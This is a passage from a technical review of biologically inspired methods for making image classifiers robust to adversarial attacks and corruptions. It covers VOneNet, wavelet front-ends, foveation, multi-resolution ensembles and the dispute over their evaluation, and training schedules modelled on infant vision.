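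The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four versions of ResNet-50. "Small attacks" is the average accuracy across several kinds of attack. Where an attack limits the change to each pixel value, the limit is 1/255, a quarter of the one usually used for ImageNet.

| Network | Clean images | Small attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
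| Adversarially trained | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Trained on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

Dapello and colleagues report that the VOneNet scored 18 points higher than the ordinary network on the average of attacks and corruptions. Nearly all of this gain comes from the attacks, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points, compared with 1.2 for corruptions. The VOneNet also nearly matches the adversarially trained network, in large part because its clean accuracy is higher. The attacks lowered the VOneNet's accuracy by about 21 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 10, which suggests that the VOneNet would fall behind under larger attacks.

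### Which parts of the V1 model matter

To find out which parts of the VOneBlock produced the gains, Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Part removed | Clean images | Small attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured filter distributions (replaced by uniform ones) | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
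| High-frequency filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| Low-frequency filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| Noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

Most of the resistance to attack depends on the noise. Without it, the network's accuracy under attack is about 20.5%, only 4 points above that of the ordinary ResNet-50. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of the VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions. The filters and the noise together improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects.

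Matching the biology more closely mattered less. Filters with uniformly distributed settings worked about as well as filters that followed the measured distributions. Removing the noise eliminated most of the model's robustness but barely changed how well it predicted V1 recordings. The correlation between V1 prediction and robustness that inspired the design therefore can't be the full explanation, and Dapello and colleagues say the relationship is far from resolved.

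The row for high-frequency filters shows that removing them made the network better on corruptions, mainly noise and blur, but worse under adversarial attack. This is another case in which relying on low frequencies did not bring adversarial robustness.

One of the lead researchers on VOneNet later extended the model to stages before the cortex. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) focuses mainly on common corruptions, where the original VOneBlock had helped least.

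### Noise and masked gradients

Noise makes robustness harder to measure. Most attacks use the gradient to determine how to change each pixel to increase the loss. If the network adds fresh noise each time it processes an image, the gradient also changes, and successive steps of the attack partly cancel out. The attack may then fail even though a perturbation within the allowed size would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

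Gradient masking raises a network's measured robust accuracy without making the network harder to fool. One warning sign is that a supposedly stronger attack lowers accuracy less than a weaker one. Another is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, and so could replace it with a picture of something else.

Dapello and colleagues allowed for the noise in their attacks and ran checks of this kind. The VOneNet's accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage. When the researchers switched the noise off during both the attack and the test, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. At these small budgets, therefore, much of the improvement came from what the later layers had learned by training with noise, rather than from the noise confusing the attacker.

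### Replacing the biology with wavelets

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 stage on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They point out that the comparison favouring VOneNet used attacks as small as one-sixteenth of the standard size. They also asked whether a stage with no settings based on monkey data would do as well.

Su and Kempe used the scattering transform instead. It filters an image with wavelets, which are short wave patterns of several sizes and orientations, keeps the strength of each response, and averages it over a small area. It then repeats the process on the results to capture more complex patterns. Su and Kempe added random noise of the same strength to every output, whereas the noise in the V1 stage grows with the response. The strength of this noise was the only setting they tuned.

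Each network in the table below is a small three-layer convolutional network whose first layer the researchers replaced with the stage named. "Multi-step attack" is the gradient attack used in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, adapted to allow for noise. Figures are accuracy in percent.

| First stage | Noise | Clean images | Multi-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Like that of neurons | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
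| V1 model | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Fixed random filters | Like that of neurons | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Wavelets | Uniform, 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets | Uniform, 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and should do at least as much damage as the multi-step attack. It does so for the adversarially trained network, but does much less for all four noisy networks. This is the first of the warning signs above, and it means the AutoAttack figures for noisy networks are too high. The lower figure in each row is safer to use.

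On that basis the V1 stage has a robust accuracy of 9.5%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing but above the 0% typical of an ordinary network at this budget. Wavelets with noise reach 24.8%, close to the 26.2% of the adversarially trained network, but their clean accuracy is 12 points lower. With weaker noise, their clean accuracy nearly matches that of the adversarially trained network, and their robust accuracy is about 5 points lower. These networks are all small, with robust accuracy far below the best on CIFAR-10, and an attack designed for the wavelet network might lower its score.

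Neither design has any real robustness without noise. Noise is not enough by itself, though, because random filters with the same noise as the V1 stage collapse under the multi-step attack. The type of noise that works depends on the filters. Uniform noise worked with the wavelets but left the V1 stage with almost no robustness to that attack.

Su and Kempe conclude that researchers don't need to copy the details of the cortex to get this effect, but the general form of V1 processing could still be responsible for it. Gabor filters are a kind of wavelet, and a complex cell, like the scattering transform, measures how strongly a pattern is present without recording its exact position. Both stages apply a fixed set of oriented filters at several scales and then add noise. The wavelet stage reduces the image to an 8 × 8 grid, while the V1 stage keeps a 32 × 32 grid, so part of the wavelet stage's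 advantage may come from discarding fine position. The experiment didn't test this separately.

The wavelet stage is closer to a simple prior than the VOneBlock is, since it has one tuned setting instead of several measured distributions. But Su and Kempe tried several noise strengths, so choosing the best one partly fits the prior to the test, as choosing the blur width does.

### Sampling an image as the retina does

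A standard network receives the same amount of detail from every part of an image, whereas the retina captures the most detail around the fixation point, where a person is looking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of making a network do the same.

In the retinal version, the network receives an image of the normal size, but with more pixels sampled from around the fixation point and fewer from the edges. The result looks like a photograph taken through a fisheye lens. Training uses random fixation points. During testing, the network processes each image from five fixed points, the centre and one near each corner, and averages the five sets of scores.

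Their second version imitates the range of filter sizes in V1. It cuts out four squares, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, around each fixation point and shrinks the larger three to 40 × 40 pixels. The smallest square shows a small area in full detail, and the largest shows most of the image coarsely. Four separate branches of the network process the squares, and a final layer combines their outputs.

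The retinal version had a clean ImageNet accuracy of 62.9%, against 59.5% for a standard ResNet-18. Some of that gain comes from using several image regions, because a network that averaged five ordinary crops reached 61.3%. The multi-scale version reached only 56.3%. Under attacks with perturbations of up to 0.02, or 5 brightness levels, both versions were more accurate than the ordinary networks in nearly all tests, by up to about 30 percentage points. The advantage varied a lot with the type of attack and disappeared at larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, both versions were less robust than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was about zero at perturbations of 0.05, or 13 levels.

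Control experiments suggest that the uneven spacing of the samples matters. Averaging over several ordinary crops did not reproduce the gain, and shrinking and enlarging the whole image evenly reduced robustness. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that uneven spacing leads the network to learn larger features, but they did not test this directly. For the multi-scale version, blurring or shrinking the image explained part of the gain, while splitting an ordinary network into branches explained none. The rest seems to come from combining views at different scales.

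They also checked for masked gradients. Accuracy fell to zero when perturbation size was unlimited, multi-step attacks did at least as much damage as single-step ones, and attacks with access to the gradient beat those without it. Running the attacks for up to 1,000 steps changed little. The gains therefore look genuine for the small perturbations where they appear.

### Blur and faded colour away from the centre

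In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) reduced the quality of the image instead of moving its pixels. Less than 1% of a person's visual field is sharp at any moment. They proposed that a lifetime of seeing objects poorly in the periphery teaches people to ignore textures and fine patterns.

Their method, R-Blur, first adds random noise to the image, to imitate the variable responses of photoreceptors. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, and blurs each by an amount that depends on the distance from the fixation point:

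σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − acuity)

Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels, W is the width of the visual field, and acuity is an estimate of how sharply people see at that distance. If the field is 224 pixels wide, the blur can reach about 11 pixels, more than four times the 2.5-pixel blur that brought CLIP's errors closest to people's. Finally, R-Blur combines the two copies, giving the colour copy more weight near the fixation point and the grey copy more weight further away.

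The network trains with random fixation points. At test time, a model that predicts where people look chooses five points for each image. That model also had to learn from data, so the complete system is less simple than the formula suggests.

Shah and Raj tested R-Blur on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Ecoset, a collection of images of everyday objects. R-Blur was 12 to 25 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet on attacked or corrupted images, and it kept most of the accuracy on clean images. Under attack, it beat the VOneBlock by up to 15 points and the uneven sampling of Vuyyuru and colleagues by up to 33. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks better, but R-Blur was up to 7 points more accurate on average on corrupted images.

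Both the blur and the loss of colour contributed to these gains. But R-Blur also adds noise, so the comparison with an ordinary network doesn't measure the effect of foveation alone. The noise may also partly explain R-Blur's lead over the uneven sampling, which has no added noise.

Shah and Raj measured R-Blur's certified accuracy, which masked gradients cannot inflate. The measure relies on randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a mathematical result guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain total size can change it. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with this guarantee. R-Blur's was close to that of a network trained for randomised smoothing, and in some cases higher. The guarantee applies only when the network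 classifies many noisy copies of each image, which takes much more computation than ordinary use.

More recent designs build foveation into vision transformers. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that gives each image patch information from three sizes of neighbourhood. At every layer, the network selects which patches to process and passes the rest on unchanged. With a target of processing half the patches, it was 81.9% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes, against 80.9% for a comparable transformer, and needed about 35% less computation.

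Akkaya and colleagues report an average gain of 27% across a set of attacks, without adversarial training, and 3% on natural corruptions. The network either processes a patch or skips it, so small changes to the image don't affect that decision until one flips it. Gradients can't be used to predict the flip, so an attack that doesn't allow for this could make the network look more robust than it is.

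Some researchers now use foveation mainly to save computation. *FOVI* (2026) adds a foveated sensor to pretrained vision transformers. The resulting networks were more accurate than matching networks without foveation that used the same limited amount of computation, and nearly as accurate as networks that process the whole image at full resolution. These comparisons don't measure resistance to attack.

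### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported much higher robustness than any of these designs. They start from the observation that the image a person classifies keeps changing. Tiny involuntary eye movements shift it on the retina, and the same object appears with different amounts of blur as the eyes move around a scene.

To imitate this, the method gives the network several versions of an image at once. A CIFAR-10 image becomes four copies, at resolutions of 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. The method adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to a common size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 numbers for each position instead of three.

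The coarse copies limit what an attacker can do with fine patterns. In the 4 × 4 copy, each pixel is the average of 64 original pixels. Changing each of those 64 pixels by 8 brightness levels typically shifts the average by about 1 level if the directions are random, but by the full 8 if they are all the same. An attacker who wants to affect every copy therefore has to make broad changes to the image, which people are more likely to notice.

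The second part of the method takes predictions from layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the responses of each layer. When they attacked the network's final answer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected the layers nearby. A vote among the layers might therefore still give the original class when an attack fools a few of them. However, each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could fool many layers together.

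Averaging the layers' scores would let one fooled layer with an extreme score decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use a rule they call CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
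3. For each class, take the middle score across layers, or the third-highest if the layers differ in quality. The class with the largest result wins.

In this made-up example, an attack has fooled layer C into giving "car" a very high score.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| CrossMax, with the middle score | 0 | −1 | −3 |

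The average picks "car", while CrossMax picks "cat".

Without adversarial training, a ResNet-152 reached about 41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the stacked copies alone and 53% with the vote among layers. Combining three such networks raised this to 72%. The combined networks reached 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. Some adversarial training raised the results to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. The best entries on the public leaderboard at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%, and all of them relied on adversarial training.

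The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so sampling error alone could move the 72% by about 8 points either way. Robustness also depended heavily on how the network was trained. It appeared only with a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, and it peaked early in training and then declined. Networks could reach high clean accuracy whether or not they were robust.

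The perturbations seemed to support the claim. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed large changes, attacks on the network produced images that people could understand. One attack turned a pear into two apples, and another turned a plain grey square into a recognisable object. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce noise. The researchers therefore proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it make sense to people.

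### The dispute over the multi-resolution ensemble

Like random noise, CrossMax can mask gradients. Each class's score comes from whichever layer ranks third or in the middle, so the gradient shows how to change that layer's score but contains little information about the others. When the attack changes that score, a different layer may take its place, and the previous gradient direction stops being useful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this switching a strength of the rule. They also checked for masked gradients and concluded that they were very unlikely to be the explanation.

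Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reached the opposite conclusion. They plotted how the loss changed around an image and found sharp spikes, but the surface became much smoother when they kept the noise fixed. They also tested the original evaluation on an altered version of the network in which every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

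The first version of their report, by four of the seven researchers, wrongly stated that a better attack reduced robust accuracy to almost zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image. Over 20 rounds, the changes could add up to 160/255, enough to cover the picture with visible noise. The researchers acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected version, which credits Fort with finding it and adds results from a separate evaluation by the other three researchers.

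The table shows each side's figures for robust accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

| Source and model | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, best model without adversarial training | AutoAttack | 72 | 48 |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, best model with adversarial training | AutoAttack | 78 | 51 |
| Zhang and colleagues, models trained with the public code | AutoAttack | 62 | 48 |
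| Zhang and colleagues, the same models | Designed for this defence | 11 | 14 |
| Fort, stronger model than in the first re-evaluation | Designed for this defence | Not given | Above 20 |

The rows from Zhang and colleagues give the clearest comparison, because only the attack changed. Most of the robustness measured with AutoAttack was not real. The test used only 100 images, but sampling error can't explain a fall from 62% to 11%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the best models from their paper, so Zhang and colleagues tested others, and the figures for the adversarially trained versions remain unchecked.

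Fort calls his result preliminary and considers this level of robustness meaningful, but it is less than half of the 48% first reported for CIFAR-100. Both sides agree that the defence has some robustness without adversarial training, and their figures for CIFAR-100 are closer to each other than to the original 48%. On CIFAR-10, the corrected 11% is similar to the 9.5% that Su and Kempe found for the V1 stage, although the multi-resolution network is much more accurate on clean images.

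Both sides also agree that people can interpret many of the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful attacks changed an image in such ways, while others looked like noise. They conclude that a resemblance to human vision can suggest a defence but can't show that it works. They still consider the multi-resolution approach useful for other purposes, such as generating images and studying what a network has learned.

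The remaining disagreement is partly about what should count as a failure. Fort argues that some successful attacks within the limit change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same classes as the network, road for a house and mountain for a sea. Two images and a short list are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. If the proportion is similar here, excluding such images would raise the scores by only a few points. The proportion could be higher for CIFAR-100, whose classes are more alike, but it would have to be several times higher to restore the original 48%.

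## Training that follows the development of infant vision

The input stages modelled on the eye remain in place after training, so an attacker can design attacks that account for them. Another approach degrades images only during training. The images first match what a newborn can see, then improve the way a child's eyesight does. The trained network receives ordinary sharp images.

### Why poor early vision might help

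A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. Acuity, the ability to make out fine detail, approaches the adult level within the first few years, according to *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. The early-blur hypothesis is that poor early vision is useful because it forces the visual system to combine information over larger areas. For example, a baby can't recognise a dog by the texture of its fur, so it has to learn to recognise the dog without fine detail, and it can already do this by the time its acuity improves.

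The main human evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts, which let light into the eye but almost no pattern. If surgeons remove the cataracts years later, the rest of the eye has already matured, so the child starts with sharper vision than a newborn and skips the blurriest stage. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that link skipping this stage to lasting problems with faces. In 2018, Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that the missing blur was the cause.

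They tested the idea on networks that learned to recognise faces. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* summarises the result. When training moved from blurred to sharp images, the filters in the first layer responded to lower spatial frequencies and covered larger areas. This training order also gave the best accuracy across different amounts of blur.

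The cataract evidence is confounded because these children missed all patterned vision early in life, not just the blurred vision, and either loss could have caused their problems with faces. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* examines people who had low acuity from birth but never lost patterned vision. They see only with rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, and have to be 6 metres from something that most people can make out from 60 to 100 metres. Their high-level vision was comparable to that of normally sighted people in dim light. This suggests that people can have good high-level vision with lifelong blur, but it doesn't show that early blur is necessary for it.

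### Blur mixed in throughout training

Networks may not keep what they learn from early blur. In earlier work, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on ImageNet pictures that gradually became sharper. The networks could recognise blurred objects at first, but quickly lost this ability when sharper images let them use fine detail. Jang and Tong therefore mixed blurred and sharp images throughout training in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024).

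Researchers trained eight convolutional architectures on greyscale ImageNet images in three ways. One set of networks saw only sharp images. For a "weak blur" set, 69% of the images were sharp and most of the rest were mildly blurred, to match how often things are out of focus in daily life. A "strong blur" set saw blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the loss of sharpness away from the centre of view.

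Training with strong blur raised the average shape bias to over 60%. Blur training also significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions, including random noise and JPEG compression, which the networks had not trained on. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, training on one distortion had helped little with others. Strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that favoured low frequencies.

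The blur-trained networks also agreed better with people on the 17 sets of images from the 2021 comparison, although one of those sets contained blurred images.

The gain in adversarial robustness was small. Under a multi-step attack, strong-blur networks were 19.6% accurate, compared with 13.6% for ordinary ones. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a quarter of one brightness level and about a sixteenth of the usual limit for ImageNet. Shao and colleagues found no gain in robustness from blurring training images, so any benefit at the usual limit is probably slight.

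### From months of age to image filters

Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and their colleagues developed a fuller imitation of infant vision, which they call the developmental visual diet. They released it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026) reports that the team is from Osnabrück University and the Freie Universität Berlin and that the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It was the cover story, according to ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster*.

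The team collected published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each training epoch (one pass through the training images) corresponds to an age, and three filters change each image to match what a person of that age can see.

The first filter is a Gaussian blur with a width in pixels of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × W / (100 × a)

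where W is the width of the image and a is acuity, written as a fraction. An acuity of 20/600, close to a newborn's, means seeing from 20 feet what an adult with normal sight can see from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20, the normal adult level.

The second filter imitates low contrast sensitivity. It splits the image into waves, removes those too weak for a person of that age to detect, and rebuilds the image from the rest. A wave disappears if its power (the square of its amplitude) is below

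T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the image, C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of its adult level, and t is age in months. β is the threshold at birth as a fraction of P_max. With β = 0.0001, the filter at first removes every wave with less than 1% of the strongest wave's amplitude. The threshold falls towards zero as C rises towards 1, and dividing by t/λ makes it fall faster from an age of λ months onwards.

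Blur weakens all fine detail, even when that detail is strong, while the contrast filter removes weak waves of any size. Their effects overlap because most of the fine detail in a photograph is weak.

The third filter mixes the colour image with a greyscale copy. At birth the result is entirely grey, and the share of the colour image then rises with colour sensitivity.

The last setting, α, determines how many months pass in each epoch. Every network trained for 300 epochs, so a smaller α means more of the training uses degraded images. The team focused on three variants.

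| Variant | Months per epoch (α) | Epochs to reach age 25 | β | λ (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-oriented | 1 | 300 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Balanced | 2 | 150 | 0.0001 | 150 |
| Accuracy-oriented | 4 | 75 | 0.0004 | 50 |

### Shape bias and hidden shapes

The main experiments used ResNet-50 and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 62.99%. The accuracy-oriented variant did better on both, at 70% and 65.03%. The shape-oriented variant reached a shape bias of 90%, close to the human level, but lost accuracy.

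These shape biases are medians across the 16 classes, so they are not exactly comparable with the pooled figures from other studies. The team says its networks rely more on shape than any previously reported. But by the usual measure, Jaini and colleagues had already found a shape bias of 99% in Imagen, and Wolff and colleagues found one of 96% in CLIP when they blurred its test images.

A second test is more informative because it doesn't set shape against a texture transferred from another object. Each image shows a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village, whose parts together form the shape of an object, such as a cat or a guitar. To name the object, a network has to use the large-scale arrangement of light and dark instead of the trees or houses. ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet named the hidden shape in 36.21% of images with the developmental diet, compared with 8.71% without it.

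Networks trained on stylised images did poorly on this test despite their high shape bias. A network can therefore score well on cue-conflict images without being able to find a shape spread across a whole scene. This supports the doubts Kim and colleagues raised about what those images measure.

The team's networks also named more hidden shapes than several much larger models, including the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The experimenters told the chat models to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of its 1,000 labels, but didn't tell them whether to name the hidden shape or the scene that formed it. For a village in the shape of a cat, either answer is reasonable. The result therefore shows which of the two the models tended to name, but not whether they could have found the cat if asked. The chat models also date from 2024 and 2025, so this comparison is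 not a good basis for ap Verlag's claim that the small networks beat large current systems.

### Which filter matters most

The team trained networks with every combination of the three filters to measure the effect of each. Acuity alone gave a shape bias of 41%, slightly above the ordinary network's 34%. Contrast sensitivity alone gave 73%, about as high as all three filters together, and it also contributed most to robustness. Acuity and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise or weather. The three filters together gave the largest overall gain in robustness.

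The team's explanation is that strong coarse waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. The contrast filter keeps the strong waves and removes the weak ones, whereas blur keeps both. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast filter affects the network for longer than blur does.

That difference in duration makes the comparison uneven, and the filters also differed in strength. The researchers tried several values of β for the contrast filter and chose one partly for its effect on shape bias, while the acuity formula fixed the strength of the blur. Jang and Tong reached a shape bias above 60% with blur alone, using strong blur throughout training. The figure for acuity may therefore be low because the blur faded too early, rather than because blur is generally ineffective. The researchers also trained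 only one network for each combination.

### Whether the order matters

To test whether the order of the stages matters, the team trained networks on the same stages in random order. From an age of about 20 months to the end of training, these networks had a consistently lower shape bias than networks trained in the natural order. This suggests that the filters do more than add variety to the training images, since the benefit of variety alone would not depend on the order. The team trained three networks in each condition, which makes this one of the better-supported controls.

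Other experiments also favour an early degraded stage. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that briefly blurring the images at the start of training gave networks a lasting advantage in learning everyday categories. Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input* describes an experiment with pictures from cameras worn on infants' heads. Networks that started with pictures typical of early infancy learned better than networks that received the pictures in random order. The youngest infants' pictures contain many simple patterns and high-contrast edges, so they differed from the later pictures in content as well as quality.

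These results are hard to reconcile with the rapid forgetting that Jang and Tong describe. In the balanced variant of the developmental diet, a strong shape bias appeared within about 10 epochs and lasted through the remaining 290, even though the second half of training used adult-quality images. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Jang and Tong's sequence used blur alone, without a contrast filter. All of Lu and colleagues' networks received some randomly blurred images throughout training, as part of the usual image alterations. When Lu and colleagues left out this random blurring, shape bias was about the same, but they did not report whether the network still recognised blurred objects equally well.

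### Accuracy on corrupted images

The team tested the balanced variant on 16 kinds of corruption. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network under noise, blur and difficult weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. As blur increased, its accuracy fell much as that of 20 human participants did, for both objects and faces. The network may still have failed on different images than people did.

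The gains on four of the 16 corruptions are less surprising, because these were types of blur and the network was trained on blurred images. The weather conditions were rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window, and the test included neither fog nor reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues found that a preference for low frequencies made networks worse on those two missing corruptions, and Jang and Tong's strong blur brought no benefit on them. The contrast filter might help with both, but this test can't show whether it does.

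### Resistance to attack

The gains against adversarial attacks were larger than those from blur alone, but they were measured at the same tiny perturbation size, 0.001. Accuracy rose from 17% to 40% under Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, and from 11% to 39% under a multi-step attack. Masked gradients probably don't explain these gains, since the finished network has no filter or random noise that could hamper the attacks.

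We can't learn much about robust accuracy in the usual sense from a budget as small as 0.001. It is about a quarter of a brightness level, and image files store only whole levels, so rounding would erase the change. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues listed were 38.8% to 62.3% accurate at 4/255, a budget about 16 times as large. The test images and networks differ, but a network that has already fallen to 39% accuracy at 0.001 would probably have very low accuracy at 4/255.

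Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training at three budgets, up to 4/255. The adversarially trained networks withstood gradient attacks well, but networks trained on the developmental diet did better against what the team calls black-box attacks. These attacks are random noise that isn't computed against the network, so they are corruptions under this report's definitions. With strong impulse noise, the networks trained on the developmental diet were about twice as accurate. They also matched or beat the adversarially trained networks on most other corruptions, though not on JPEG compression.

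The developmental diet is therefore a competitive way to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but it does not replace adversarial training as a defense against attackers. Training with it took less than a quarter of the computing time. Infobae quotes Kietzmann as saying that the filters hardly affect training time and that the finished network runs at its original speed.

### How simple the prior is

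The developmental diet has only three tuned settings, and its age curves come from measurements of people. But those measurements don't determine how many months of development each training epoch should cover, and this choice has a large effect. The three variants follow the same development, yet their shape bias ranges from 70% to 90%.

The team tried four values of α, four of β and three of λ, which makes 48 combinations if they tested every one. They used a smaller version of ecoset with 280,000 images and 112 categories, 12 of them added to match the classes in the cue-conflict test. They then chose settings that gave different balances between accuracy and shape bias, and used those settings unchanged on full ecoset, on ImageNet and with other architectures.

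The researchers chose the settings partly for their shape-bias scores, so the settings do not count as fixed in advance for that measure. The results on corruptions and attacks are better evidence for a simple prior, because those tests apparently played no part in the choice. The researchers also used the same settings across datasets and architectures, which makes it less likely that the settings suit only one network.

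### A test by another group

Cai and colleagues independently tested a similar idea in networks that learned without labels from videos of objects seen from all sides. They increased colour over five stages while reducing the blur width from 4 pixels to 0, and used no contrast filter. The networks also learned to give neighbouring video frames similar internal descriptions, because objects look much the same from one moment to the next.

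Each of the three components improved accuracy on corrupted images, as did all three together. Cai and colleagues then used the combination for the first 30% of training and standard methods for the rest, keeping the link between neighbouring frames throughout. This outperformed standard training alone on object recognition and depth perception. They chose 30% by searching for the value that performed best, so this setting too was tuned.

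The experiment supports the general idea of starting with degraded images, but it is not a replication of the developmental visual diet. It leaves out the filter that mattered most in the Osnabrück experiments and does not test robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Blurring during training or at test time

Wolff and colleagues raised an ordinary network's shape bias to 80% just by blurring the test images. If shape bias were the only goal, 300 epochs of training that simulates infant visual development would be an inefficient way to achieve it.

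The developmental diet has an advantage over test-time blur because the finished network can still use fine detail. Test-time blur removes that detail, so it can't help when the answer depends on it, as when distinguishing two similar breeds of dog. Test-time blur also made CLIP less accurate, while the accuracy-oriented variant of the diet was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

Researchers could test how much the training itself adds by blurring the hidden-shape images and showing them to an ordinary network. The shapes consist of coarse patterns of light and dark, so the ordinary network might find many of them in the blurred images. If it found as many as the specially trained network, the training would mainly have taught that network to ignore detail. If it found far fewer, that would be better evidence that early poor vision teaches a network to combine information across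 an image.

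## Training on brain recordings and human judgements

Each prior discussed so far copies a property of human vision that researchers chose, such as blur, noise or a reliance on shape. They can avoid choosing one by training a network to imitate brain recordings or human judgements. The network may then learn whatever people or animals use, even if nobody has identified it. If it withstands attacks that fool a network with a hand-written prior, that prior is missing something. Brain recordings are not a simple prior, because they contain many thousands of measurements, but they do not describe the distortions used in the test.

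### A second target for training

The usual method adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × ‖n(z) − r(x)‖²

Here x is an image, z is the response of one of the network's internal layers, and r(x) is the brain's response to the same image. A small extra part of the network, n, is trained to predict r(x) from z. α determines how much this prediction counts in training, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. With a larger α, the layer has to represent what the brain response contains, and the classifier has to use that same layer. After training, n is no longer needed, and the network takes ordinary images as input.

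Another version instead trains the network so that two photographs that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. Li and colleagues used this version for the mouse-guided network in their study of spatial frequency.

ImageNet has over a million training images, but recordings usually cover only a few thousand. Researchers therefore often train a separate network to predict brain responses, then use its predictions as r(x) when training the main network on images without recordings.

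### Recordings from monkeys

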